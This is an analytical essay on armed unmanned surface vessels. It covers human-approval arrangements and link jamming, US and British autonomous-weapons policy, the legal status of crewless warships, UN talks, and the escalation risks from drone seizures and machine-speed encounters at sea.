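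The exercise demonstrated that someone ashore could control live fire from an unmanned boat. It was an easy test of that person's judgment because everyone knew the object was a target. Binnie's *US 5th Fleet arms USV with loitering munitions* adds that the target was floating in one place and that the munition's camera feed helped guide it in. Neither account mentions jamming.

A vessel that needs approval for each shot cannot fire without a link to its operator, so an enemy can prevent it from firing by jamming the link. If the link is too weak for video but still carries short messages, the operator might approve a shot based on an old image. To prevent this, software could reject any approval based on images more than a few seconds old.

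A person can instead approve a target before launch and leave the rest to the weapon, as with many homing missiles. Someone picks a ship, the missile flies to where the ship should be, and its seeker homes in on what it finds there. Jamming the operator's link after launch doesn't affect the missile, but nobody can call it back unless it has a separate link for that.

The approval also becomes outdated while the weapon travels, and a boat travels for much longer than a missile. A missile flying at 270 metres a second covers 100 kilometres in about six minutes, in which time a ship at 20 knots moves less than four kilometres. An explosive boat at 35 knots takes about 93 minutes, and the ship could by then be 57 kilometres away. An innocent vessel may be closer to the expected position than the target is. An approval for a slow weapon ought to have an expiry time and a boundary, and the weapon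 ought to abort the attack if it passes either.

The loosest arrangement is to approve a class of targets in an area, for example any enemy missile boat inside a certain rectangle until noon on Thursday. The software then identifies which vessels belong to the class and selects when to attack them. Automatic ship-defence guns can work in a similar way at short range, but on a crewed ship someone aboard can switch them off. A USV that loses its link under such an order keeps attacking until the time runs out, even if a ceasefire starts on Wednesday, because the order to stop cannot reach it.

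| What a person approves | Link fails before firing | Link fails after firing |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot | The vessel holds fire | The munition aborts or continues, depending on its design |
| A target before launch | The vessel holds fire, unless its orders let it attack that target until the approval expires | The weapon continues toward the target |
| A class of targets in an area | The vessel keeps selecting and attacking targets within its limits | The weapon continues, and the vessel may fire again |

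A navy can combine these. The USV in the strait might need approval for each missile but have standing permission to defend itself with a machine gun. It might also lose permissions when it loses contact, so that it could attack a class of targets only while someone was watching.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on such arrangements is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. The January 2023 text is the latest publicly known version, but it may no longer be in force in December 2026.

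The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects targets itself, but its operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a fire-and-forget missile, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

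A "specific target group" can be a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a type of vessel. A missile that someone launches at a chosen ship is therefore semi-autonomous, while a USV that searches for any ship of a given class to attack is autonomous. The directive does not apply to mines or to munitions that an operator guides manually, so it may not cover a simple explosive boat.

Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem.

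The directive mainly requires that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive does not define which levels are appropriate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment. That is reasonable, since a gun shooting down missiles over an empty sea needs less supervision than one pointed at boats in a crowded strait. But the vagueness gives outsiders little basis for arguing that a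 particular weapon breaks the rule.

In practice, much depends on a senior review. Three officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, there is another review, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that:

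- the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area that its commanders intend, and otherwise stops or asks for more input
- realistic tests include an enemy who is trying to interfere
- operators can understand the controls and know how to deactivate the system
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon

A large change to the software, mission, targets or environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

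Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and certain defensive ones. One exemption lets an operator-supervised weapon select and attack "materiel targets" to defend a deployed vessel that is remotely piloted or autonomous. The USV in the strait could therefore carry, without a senior review, a gun that fires on approaching boats by itself. Unlike the matching exemption for crewed ships, this one is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks (ones in which many weapons arrive together). It is not obvious that a speedboat with people in it is a "materiel target". The directive refers readers to a separate military dictionary for the meaning of "materiel".

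This is looser than the 2012 policy, whose exemption covered the defence of crewed platforms and installations and did not allow a weapon to select humans as targets.

The Department of Defense's earlier policy, from 2012, also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version contains no such sentence.

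Other parts of the newer text impose some of the same limits. A semi-autonomous weapon that could choose its own targets after losing contact would by definition be an autonomous weapon, and would need the senior review unless an exemption applied. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area must either stop or get more input from an operator, so if it has lost contact, it must stop. Removing the old rule therefore changed less than it might seem, especially since the rule never applied to autonomous weapons.

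The defensive exemption is harder to reconcile with a lost link. Operators of a supervised weapon are meant to be able to end an engagement even if the system fails, and the directive's list of causes of failure includes "communications degradation" and jamming. On a strict reading, a gun on a USV qualifies as supervised only if it stops firing when the link drops. This requirement is not explicit in the directive, and a designer could argue that operators need only be able to intervene while the link is working.

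### The 2026 dispute in Washington

Several events made this fairly obscure policy a subject of public argument. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. The AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive actions. In June, Trump ordered that the directive be updated.

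In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what was going into the update and whether the Pentagon group responsible for autonomous warfare had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This may describe what US forces do, but the 2023 text doesn't require it and sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input.

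Specialists disagreed about the definitions too. The CSIS paper argues that the Pentagon should widen "autonomous weapon system" to include the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike. If a program ashore picks the target ships and a USV only launches the missiles, a definition applied only to the USV misses the software that made the decision. But CSIS would include any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could make the category so large that the directive's reviewers would struggle to examine every agent closely.

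Tan would keep the existing categories and make them more precise. In one of Tan's examples, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks, or who would answer for a mistake. A flotilla could easily scatter in the same way, especially if the attacking boats were slow. Tan reads the directive as not currently authorising offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has not directly said that it is deploying none. Tan also mentions that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, might eventually produce such weapons.

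Congress is working on its own rules. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would write the senior review into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but specify in more detail what systems must provide. Operators would need ways to supervise the system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to send them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

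Supervising an unmanned vessel, intervening in its actions and controlling it manually all require a working communications link. The provisions listed by Arms Control Today include fail-safe mechanisms, but these are meant to allow manual control, which does not help when the link is down. The committee also relied heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

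House members added a plan for guidelines on AI that recommends or influences the use of force, including software for planning and choosing targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The plan comes closer to addressing the software that concerns CSIS.

There is no clear public sign that the Senate rules had become law by early December. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it. The committee's draft also called for a new command for autonomous systems, which still lacked legislation on 30 November, when its planners wrote a memo about what Hegseth could do if Congress did not act. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo but does not cover whether the weapons rules became law.

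### Britain's policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, covers the Royal Navy and the other services. It does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand.

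The British wording is about as flexible as the American. A person who approved a class of targets in an area would arguably count as involved because they set the limits. Britain is more explicit that control can come before the mission, which makes its policy easier to apply to a vessel that is expected to lose contact. But because control can come that early, "human involvement" does not guarantee that anyone is watching when the weapon fires.

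### Can a vessel with no crew be a warship?

Even if a navy's policy allows a USV to attack, the law of the sea may be an obstacle. Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries the external marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". A USV can easily meet the ownership and marking requirements, but the officer and crew requirements are harder to meet.

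The definition goes back to efforts to stop governments from licensing private ships to fight. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea, such as attacking enemy ships, stopping and searching merchant vessels, and enforcing blockades.

A remote commander arguably satisfies the definition, because Article 29 does not state where the officer has to be. The article's purpose is to make sure that someone answerable to the state controls the ship's guns, and a navy can discipline an officer ashore as easily as one at sea. Operators at a control station do much of what a crew does, under the same discipline. Similarly, IMO's new code for merchant ships keeps a human master responsible even when nobody is aboard.

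The opposing argument starts from the ordinary meaning of the words. A ship "manned by a crew" has people on it, and the governments that agreed to the text in 1982 would have had such ships in mind. Warships also have duties that are hard to carry out remotely, such as rescuing survivors. A remote officer can command the ship only while the link works, and an officer whose orders cannot reach it for three days has less control than "command" normally implies. A submarine's commander may also be out of contact with headquarters for days, but is aboard and can still give the crew orders.

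I find the case for remote command fairly persuasive when naval officers have a good communications link and a manageable number of vessels. The case is weaker for a long mission without contact. It is weakest when a company's employees operate the vessel, an arrangement the US Navy has been exploring, because civilian contractors are not normally subject to regular armed forces discipline.

If a USV is not a warship, its navy can still argue that it is a weapon. A torpedo does not need a crew, and armed forces can lawfully fire on ships from a coastal missile battery. This argument works well for an explosive boat, but it is much harder to make for a 50-metre vessel that patrols for months and launches its own missiles. On the strict view, such a vessel could not lawfully attack independently, but it might serve as a remote launcher for a crewed warship whose captain decided on each attack.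 Its navy would also have a weak legal case for using it to stop and search merchant ships.

Whether an unmanned vessel is a warship matters less for self-defence, since a state may defend its other ships too. In a war, the enemy may attack the vessel as a military objective either way.

### Should a person approve every attack?

People who want human approval for each attack point out that the law requires judgments that software cannot make, especially about intent and civilian harm. A person can also notice that the situation differs from what planners expected and refuse to attack. If an attack is unlawful, there is someone to hold responsible. Human approval also limits the damage from a software fault. Without it, 30 vessels running the same faulty classifier may all misidentify fishing boats on the same day, while one captain's error would affect only one vessel.

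The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has pressed for human control, though not necessarily over each shot. Its president told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest by target, area, duration and scale. Some orders to attack a class of target could meet those restrictions if the targets were military objects in an area free of civilians.

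Opponents of shot-by-shot approval point first to jamming. CSIS describes the link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, including USVs, because most of them become useless when an enemy cuts it. A navy that requires approval for every shot therefore gives its enemy an easy way to disarm its vessels. The operator may also run out of time. If ten boats attack from four nautical miles at 40 knots, they arrive in six minutes, but ten decisions at 45 seconds each take seven and a half. A hurried operator may also accept whatever the software recommends. NOTUS reports that the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that had been labelled a military site in data that was reportedly outdated. The Pentagon maintains that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If one was in the loop for this strike, that person did not catch the error.

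CSIS adds that rivals will not wait, though its evidence is mixed. It says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, but concludes elsewhere in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded autonomy that works from start to finish without a link.

I think jamming is a strong argument against requiring a live link up to the moment of impact, but a much weaker one for letting software choose targets. A commander who approves an attack on a particular ship before launch has already made the decision, and jamming cannot undo it. This works for planned attacks on ships whose position is known, but not when the vessel has to find its targets after losing contact. In that case, a navy has to choose between missing some targets and accepting some attacks that nobody has specifically approved.

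The need for speed is a good argument for automatic defence against missiles, which may leave only seconds to respond. It is less convincing for the boat in the strait, because six minutes is enough time for one decision if someone is paying attention. If the link is down, a USV with nobody aboard can retreat or accept damage. The case for automatic defence is stronger if boats come in tens, or if the capture of the USV's missiles would be a disaster.

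### UN talks after the 2026 deadline

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

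In November, the members met in Geneva for a week. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit machines killing without human control. Halfway through the meeting, 98 countries supported a legally binding instrument, according to a count by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

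On 21 November, the members agreed to spend two more years on the issue. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to making it binding. The conference's chair described this as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language, and either country could still block a text in 2028.

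## Do unmanned vessels make escalation at sea more likely?

A navy that deploys an unmanned vessel has to consider when the vessel may fire and what happens if a rival sinks it, tows it away or misunderstands what it is doing. Escalation is an increase in the intensity of a conflict or a widening of its area. Strategists often picture it as a ladder, with diplomatic protests near the bottom, shows of force and limited strikes higher up, and all-out war at the top. A state can escalate deliberately. It can also escalate inadvertently, when its rival sees a planned step as more serious than intended, or accidentally, for instance when a faulty boat enters a foreign harbour.

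### Effects of having no crew

USVs may make escalation less likely because sinking one kills no sailors. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is imperfect because the jet was also Russia's second loss in two months, but it illustrates the theory of "remote-controlled restraint" that *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tests. The theory holds that officials who have lost only a machine see less need to destroy the weapon that hit it. They are also less angry, which makes them less willing to take risks. With no prisoners or funerals, they can play down the loss or keep it secret, and with nobody to rescue, they have more time to decide.

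But the lack of a crew also changes how people act before an incident. An owner may send an uncrewed boat closer to a rival's coast than it would send sailors, and the rival may be more willing to ram or seize it. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone or something else would suffer the harm.

An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, cites a clash on 10 February 2018 as an example of moral hazard. An armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, where Iran would probably not have risked a pilot. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia stepped in to calm the situation. The exchange began with a drone, but the last round of strikes followed the loss of a crewed jet, so the episode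 partly supports both views.

The overall risk depends on how many dangerous incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. As a hypothetical example, suppose a crewed patrol has one such incident a year, with a 5% chance of escalation, and the chance falls to 1% when nobody is aboard. Replacing the patrol with unmanned boats reduces the risk as long as they have fewer than five incidents a year. If the navy sends out twice as many boats and rivals harass each of them three times as often, there will be six incidents, and the risk will be higher than before. A mild reaction to the loss of one unmanned boat therefore does not show that using such boats lowers the overall risk.

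Rivals can also misread an unmanned vessel. When a destroyer turns toward another ship, the other captain can assume that someone on the destroyer ordered the turn. When a USV does the same, the captain can't tell by watching whether an operator ordered the turn, the software is avoiding a fishing boat, or the USV has lost its communications link and is heading home.

Software may also react faster than leaders can. Suppose two unmanned vessels from rival navies meet, each programmed to answer any threatening move with a slightly stronger one. If each response takes two seconds, the vessels can exchange six moves in 12 seconds. People supervising an automated vessel may need more than 20 seconds just to take over, and a call to a government minister would take much longer.

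### Wargames about lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg tested remote-controlled restraint in seven wargames with 28 players who all had military experience. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five that each acted as a US military planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia is in a territorial dispute with a US ally and shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small crewed aircraft, and that all four people aboard had died. The teams had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

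All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that had lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred measures such as a formal protest, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force. Two of the crewed-aircraft teams decided to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Only one drone team recommended an operation to recover or destroy the wreckage, and only if it was easy. An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," while players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill.

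If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever the type of aircraft, the chance of all three being in the crewed group was 1 in 35. That is suggestive, but Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that there were too few games for statistical inference. He therefore also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths do not fully explain the difference.

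Several players on the drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft, and one team threatened to use force if it lost another drone. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken as losses mount, especially in countries with few drones. In another wargame, he found support for the idea that leaders are more likely to shoot down a rival's drones when they expect little retaliation. He still argues that the muted response helps control escalation. This is plausible for any one incident, but we still don't know whether the extra incidents outweigh the benefit.

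The results apply only partly to USVs. The players were Americans with military backgrounds, whereas elected politicians often make such decisions and may care more about public opinion. The players also faced a script rather than an opponent who could respond. A Predator cost just over $4 million, which led one player to call it "a mostly disposable asset", but the US Navy's new medium USVs cost ten times as much on average.

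Price may matter less than this suggests. In 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone worth $130 million. According to The Forge, President Trump ordered a strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States responded with cyberattacks instead. Trump said publicly that a person aboard would have made a big difference. Even so, the loss of an unmanned aircraft nearly led the United States to bomb Iran.

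A more basic difference is that an aircraft is usually lost within seconds, while a captured boat can stay afloat for days. Lin-Greenberg's teams never faced a situation like this, in which the owner can send a ship to recover the boat and the captor can return it.

### RAND's game and the CNA review

RAND, a US research organisation, used a wargame to study what happens when machines make some of the decisions. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a RAND interview with the researcher Yuna Wong, describes a scenario in which China has become the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all sides have autonomous systems and AI.

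RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, and the systems' speed then led to inadvertent escalation. RAND's researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than unmanned ones, although replacing crewed forces with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker commitment to allies. They also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that the other side wants to de-escalate.

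These dangers depend on how much the machines are allowed to do by themselves. A boat with standing permission to defend itself could start a machine-speed exchange of fire, while a patrol boat whose gun fires only when a person ashore pulls the trigger cannot. A commander who grants that permission to show resolve also gives up time to think. RAND's findings come from a single wargame, which can show that rapid escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

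For *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, researchers at the Center for Naval Analyses (now CNA), a US research centre, reviewed past operations with unmanned systems instead of running a wargame. They examined how the systems expected between 2017 and 2025 would affect competition at sea short of war, and concluded that unmanned systems can make deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation more likely.

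CNA's researchers also noted that remote operators working far from the region may know the orders that apply there less well than a crew on the spot, and that superiors may supervise them less closely because nobody's life is at risk. A boat might then do something its own government would not have wanted.

Some of their findings suggest that unmanned vessels could make escalation less likely. A commander may be careless with an empty boat, but may also be more patient, accepting a risk of attack that would be intolerable with sailors aboard. The lack of casualties also reduces pressure to retaliate, although an owner may act to recover or destroy valuable technology. The Forge criticises CNA's work as largely conceptual and short of real cases. CNA's main conclusions indeed describe how unmanned systems can affect escalation, without an estimate of the net effect.

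### Panter's argument about ships

Jonathan Panter, a former US Navy surface warfare officer, argues that naval officers are wrong to assume that unmanned ships reduce the risk of escalation. He wrote after a Russian fighter broke the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, forcing it to crash. He accepts that incidents like this one seem to support the view that unmanned systems encourage restraint, but doubts that it applies to vessels at sea.

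His main objection is that navies will use unmanned vessels as parts of a network. Losing one scout may not matter much, but if a rival hacks one vessel and uses it to reach others, or disables the satellite that connects them, a fleet could lose much of its ability to see or fight. Its commanders might see the loss as the start of a war and feel pressure to strike before things got worse. Unmanned scouts are also attractive targets for a country planning to attack first, because destroying them would blind the enemy.

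Panter also considers crisis bargaining, in which governments try to convince each other that they would rather fight than give way. A government can make a threat more credible by giving up its ability to back down. For example, it could send a vessel that nobody can recall to run a blockade, leaving the other side to decide whether to fire. A remotely controlled boat would leave the government a way out, but the blockading navy might not be able to tell which kind it was facing. The government could even pretend that it had no way to recall a remotely controlled boat.

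The risk of escalation is greater if the boat loses contact with its owner. If the blockading navy jams a boat that is programmed to continue its mission without contact, the owner can no longer back down by recalling it. The navy could easily cause this by mistake, because jamming is an obvious way to try to stop a boat without firing at it.

A drone aircraft returns to base within hours, where technicians can examine it, but a ship may stay at sea for weeks with nobody aboard to find out whether a failure came from a worn part or a cyberattack. Navies also expect to put small crews on some of these vessels for years, so an attacker might sink a ship it believes to be empty and kill the people inside.

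The most serious danger in Panter's account is that unmanned sensors could push a country towards using nuclear weapons first. A country that relies on missile submarines for nuclear retaliation needs them to stay hidden. If a rival deploys large numbers of small unmanned sensors at sea, perhaps because they seem harmless without weapons or crews, that country may fear losing its submarines and feel pressure to strike before it does. Panter also mentions an opposing view, that putting sensors and weapons on separate vessels could be stabilising because it makes offensive forces easier to tell apart from defensive ones.

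Panter acknowledges that much of this is projection, since navies had hardly used unmanned vessels when he wrote. His distinction between one loss and damage to a whole fleet is persuasive, but none of Lin-Greenberg's scenarios tested it.

### Seizures and a strike

On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up a small underwater glider in the South China Sea while the crew of the USNS *Bowditch*, a US survey ship, was trying to recover it. China claimed the glider was a hazard to navigation. The United States called the seizure unlawful and demanded the glider back. China returned it five days later.

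Iran seized American unmanned boats twice within a week in 2022. The boats were Saildrones, small wind-driven craft that carry cameras and other sensors. On 29 August, a Revolutionary Guards ship began towing one in the Gulf. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians let it go after about four hours. On 1 September, an Iranian frigate in the Red Sea took two more aboard. Two American destroyers responded, and the frigate's crew returned the boats the next day, though US officials said cameras were missing. Iran, like China, said it was protecting shipping.

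These cases support both sides of the argument. China and Iran took vessels they would have been much less likely to take with sailors aboard. The United States never opened fire and got the vessels back within days. But the vessels were small, unarmed and fairly cheap, and their captors had little to gain from keeping them. The capture of a USV carrying missiles would be much harder for both governments to resolve without escalation.

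The 2026 cases are different because they happened during a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, and the Strait of Hormuz has been one of the main battlegrounds since, according to Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026).

On 8 September, the Revolutionary Guards announced they had captured a US underwater drone at the entrance to the strait. Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre vehicle that costs about $2.5 million and can operate for up to ten days. The Pentagon replied that a drone had "malfunctioned more than a day ago" while surveying the area (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). It described the drone as an older model that had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar, but did not address Iran's claim of capture.

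A government might say this to play down the loss of a machine. But if the drone had already failed, Iran may simply have collected it, which would take much less boldness than capturing a working one. Two weeks later, the Guards' spokesman said Iran would begin reverse-engineering the drone, according to *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV. There is no public sign that Iran has returned it.

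On 29 November, US forces saw the Revolutionary Guards launch a USV, according to a US Central Command statement in JC Post's *U.S. forces destroy Iranian sea drone in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Central Command said the boat was trying to lay mines and that an American aircraft destroyed it with a guided munition before it could lay any.

Losing the boat did not deter Iran from launching another on 3 December, which a US aircraft also destroyed (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*). The next day, the Guards claimed that three oil tankers had hit mines. Nobody has independently confirmed similar claims from earlier that week. Attacks with unidentified projectiles on merchant ships also continued, but it is impossible to say whether any of this was a response to the strikes, because Iran was already fighting.

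It is also unclear whether the lack of a crew made the United States readier to fire. In August, it had struck two launchers on an Iranian island that were loaded with mine-carrying rockets, and earlier in the war it had destroyed much of Iran's conventional navy. The lack of a crew may have mattered more to Iran. Eric Lob, a specialist in international relations, told Newsweek that unmanned craft let Iran lay mines with less risk to its personnel. If so, they may help keep a mining campaign going after it has become too dangerous for crewed boats, which could prolong a war without escalating it.

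### What may an owner do to protect an unmanned vessel?

Other states have no jurisdiction over a ship with sovereign immunity, so their officials may not board, search or seize it. Under Articles 95 and 96 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, warships have complete immunity on the high seas, and so do ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service. The same rules apply in the exclusive economic zones beyond each country's territorial sea. A navy's USV can therefore have immunity even if it doesn't qualify as a warship because it has no crew.

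The craft must still be a ship, and the convention does not define the word. A 50-metre vessel that crosses oceans clearly looks like one, while a glider that two people can lift looks more like equipment. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* (2024) suggests that international agreements could help clarify the status of unmanned vessels. Even if a glider isn't a ship, it is still government property. The United States holds that a state owns its lost military craft until it expressly gives them up, so finding one adrift does not entitle anyone to keep it.

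A private contractor operated Saildrones for the US Navy, so a captor could argue that they were commercial craft without immunity. The Navy could answer that they were on government service under its direction. Another country's captain cannot easily tell from the outside who is operating a boat.

Even though a warship has immunity, a coastal state can order it to leave the territorial sea if it breaks the state's rules. A state may also defend itself against a vessel that attacks it, whether or not the vessel has immunity.

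If a foreign crew tries to take an unmanned vessel in peacetime, its owner can send a ship, demand the vessel's release by radio, follow the captors and protest through diplomats. The owner can also erase the vessel's data remotely if the link still works. The US Navy went no further than these measures in response to the Saildrone seizures, and it succeeded.

Using force is much harder to justify. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an "armed attack", and lawyers disagree about whether towing away an unmanned boat is one. The United States has long maintained that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence, while the International Court of Justice has set a higher threshold. The court's 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment did not rule out that mining a single military vessel might be enough, but the vessel in that case was a crewed American frigate.

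Even if a right of self-defence exists, any force must be necessary and proportionate. Killing sailors to recover a few commercial cameras would fail that test. An owner would have a better argument if the captors were about to obtain working missiles, especially if it had first tried to stop them by disabling their tow.

In wartime, immunity does not protect military vessels and equipment from the enemy, which may attack them or capture and keep them. The United States would therefore have little legal basis for demanding the Dive-LD back, although it had a good claim to its glider in peacetime in 2016. For the same reason, it could treat Iran's USV as a military target whether or not the boat was about to lay mines.

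Legal uncertainty can contribute to escalation. In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) examines unmanned craft in the "gray zone", where states compete through hostile acts short of war, and suggests that friction between these craft and maritime law may lead to unpredictable escalation. In 2016, China could say it was removing a hazard, while the United States saw the theft of a protected vessel. If each government believes the law is on its side, each may see the other's next move as the first provocation.

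### Agreements on encounters at sea

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships followed, crowded and sometimes hit one another. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the two governments promised that their ships would obey the collision regulations, stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents.

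*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study by Thomas Shugart for the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near misses but didn't eliminate them. Soviet warships were still pushing against American ships in the 1980s.

In 2014, the navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a voluntary set of common safety procedures, signals and radio phrases for ships that meet unexpectedly. China still took the American glider two years later. The code offers little protection against deliberate seizure because it is meant for chance encounters.

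Neither agreement suits unmanned vessels well. The 1972 text, like the law of the sea, defines a warship as having a crew, so a USV might count only as a naval auxiliary, or might not be covered at all. Both agreements also assume that someone can answer a signal. A USV with a working link can relay a radio call to its operator, but if the link is lost, there will be no reply unless its designers have programmed one.

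Shugart proposes extending such agreements to unmanned craft through confidence-building measures, which make military behaviour easier to predict. He recommends that the United States first make a unilateral declaration, coordinated with its allies, then negotiate modest changes to its existing agreements with China, and leave more ambitious rules for later.

| | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | CUES, 2014 | Shugart's proposals |
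|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | The United States and the Soviet Union | Navies around the western Pacific | The United States and its allies at first, then China |
| Legal form | Binding agreement | Voluntary code | Declaration, followed by negotiated measures |
| Main content | Safe distances, no simulated attacks, yearly meetings | Safety procedures, signals and radio phrases | Standard signals, shared radio frequencies, no blinding of sensors or control links, no nuclear weapons on unmanned craft |
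| Unmanned vessels | Not designed for them | Mentions unmanned aircraft, but surface vessels need new provisions | The main subject |

One proposal would require unmanned craft to signal when their operators have lost control of them. Ships already do something similar. A vessel that cannot manoeuvre as the collision regulations require shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day. A signal for a lost link could prevent a rival from mistaking a fault for a threat, but it would also reveal that nobody was watching the boat, which would help anyone who wanted to steal it. Navies might accept that risk for a cheap survey boat but not for one carrying missiles.

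The promise not to jam control links would help too, because fewer boats would lose contact. Jamming would then breach an agreement, though the owner would still have to show that someone had jammed the boat, not just that its radio had failed.

Shugart prefers rules that each side can check. Another navy can see a vessel's position, movements, lights and markings, and sometimes its weapons, but it cannot easily tell whether a person or software is steering, or what the software will do if someone comes too close. These hidden facts matter most for escalation at machine speed, so rules about visible behaviour would mainly help prevent collisions and misunderstandings.

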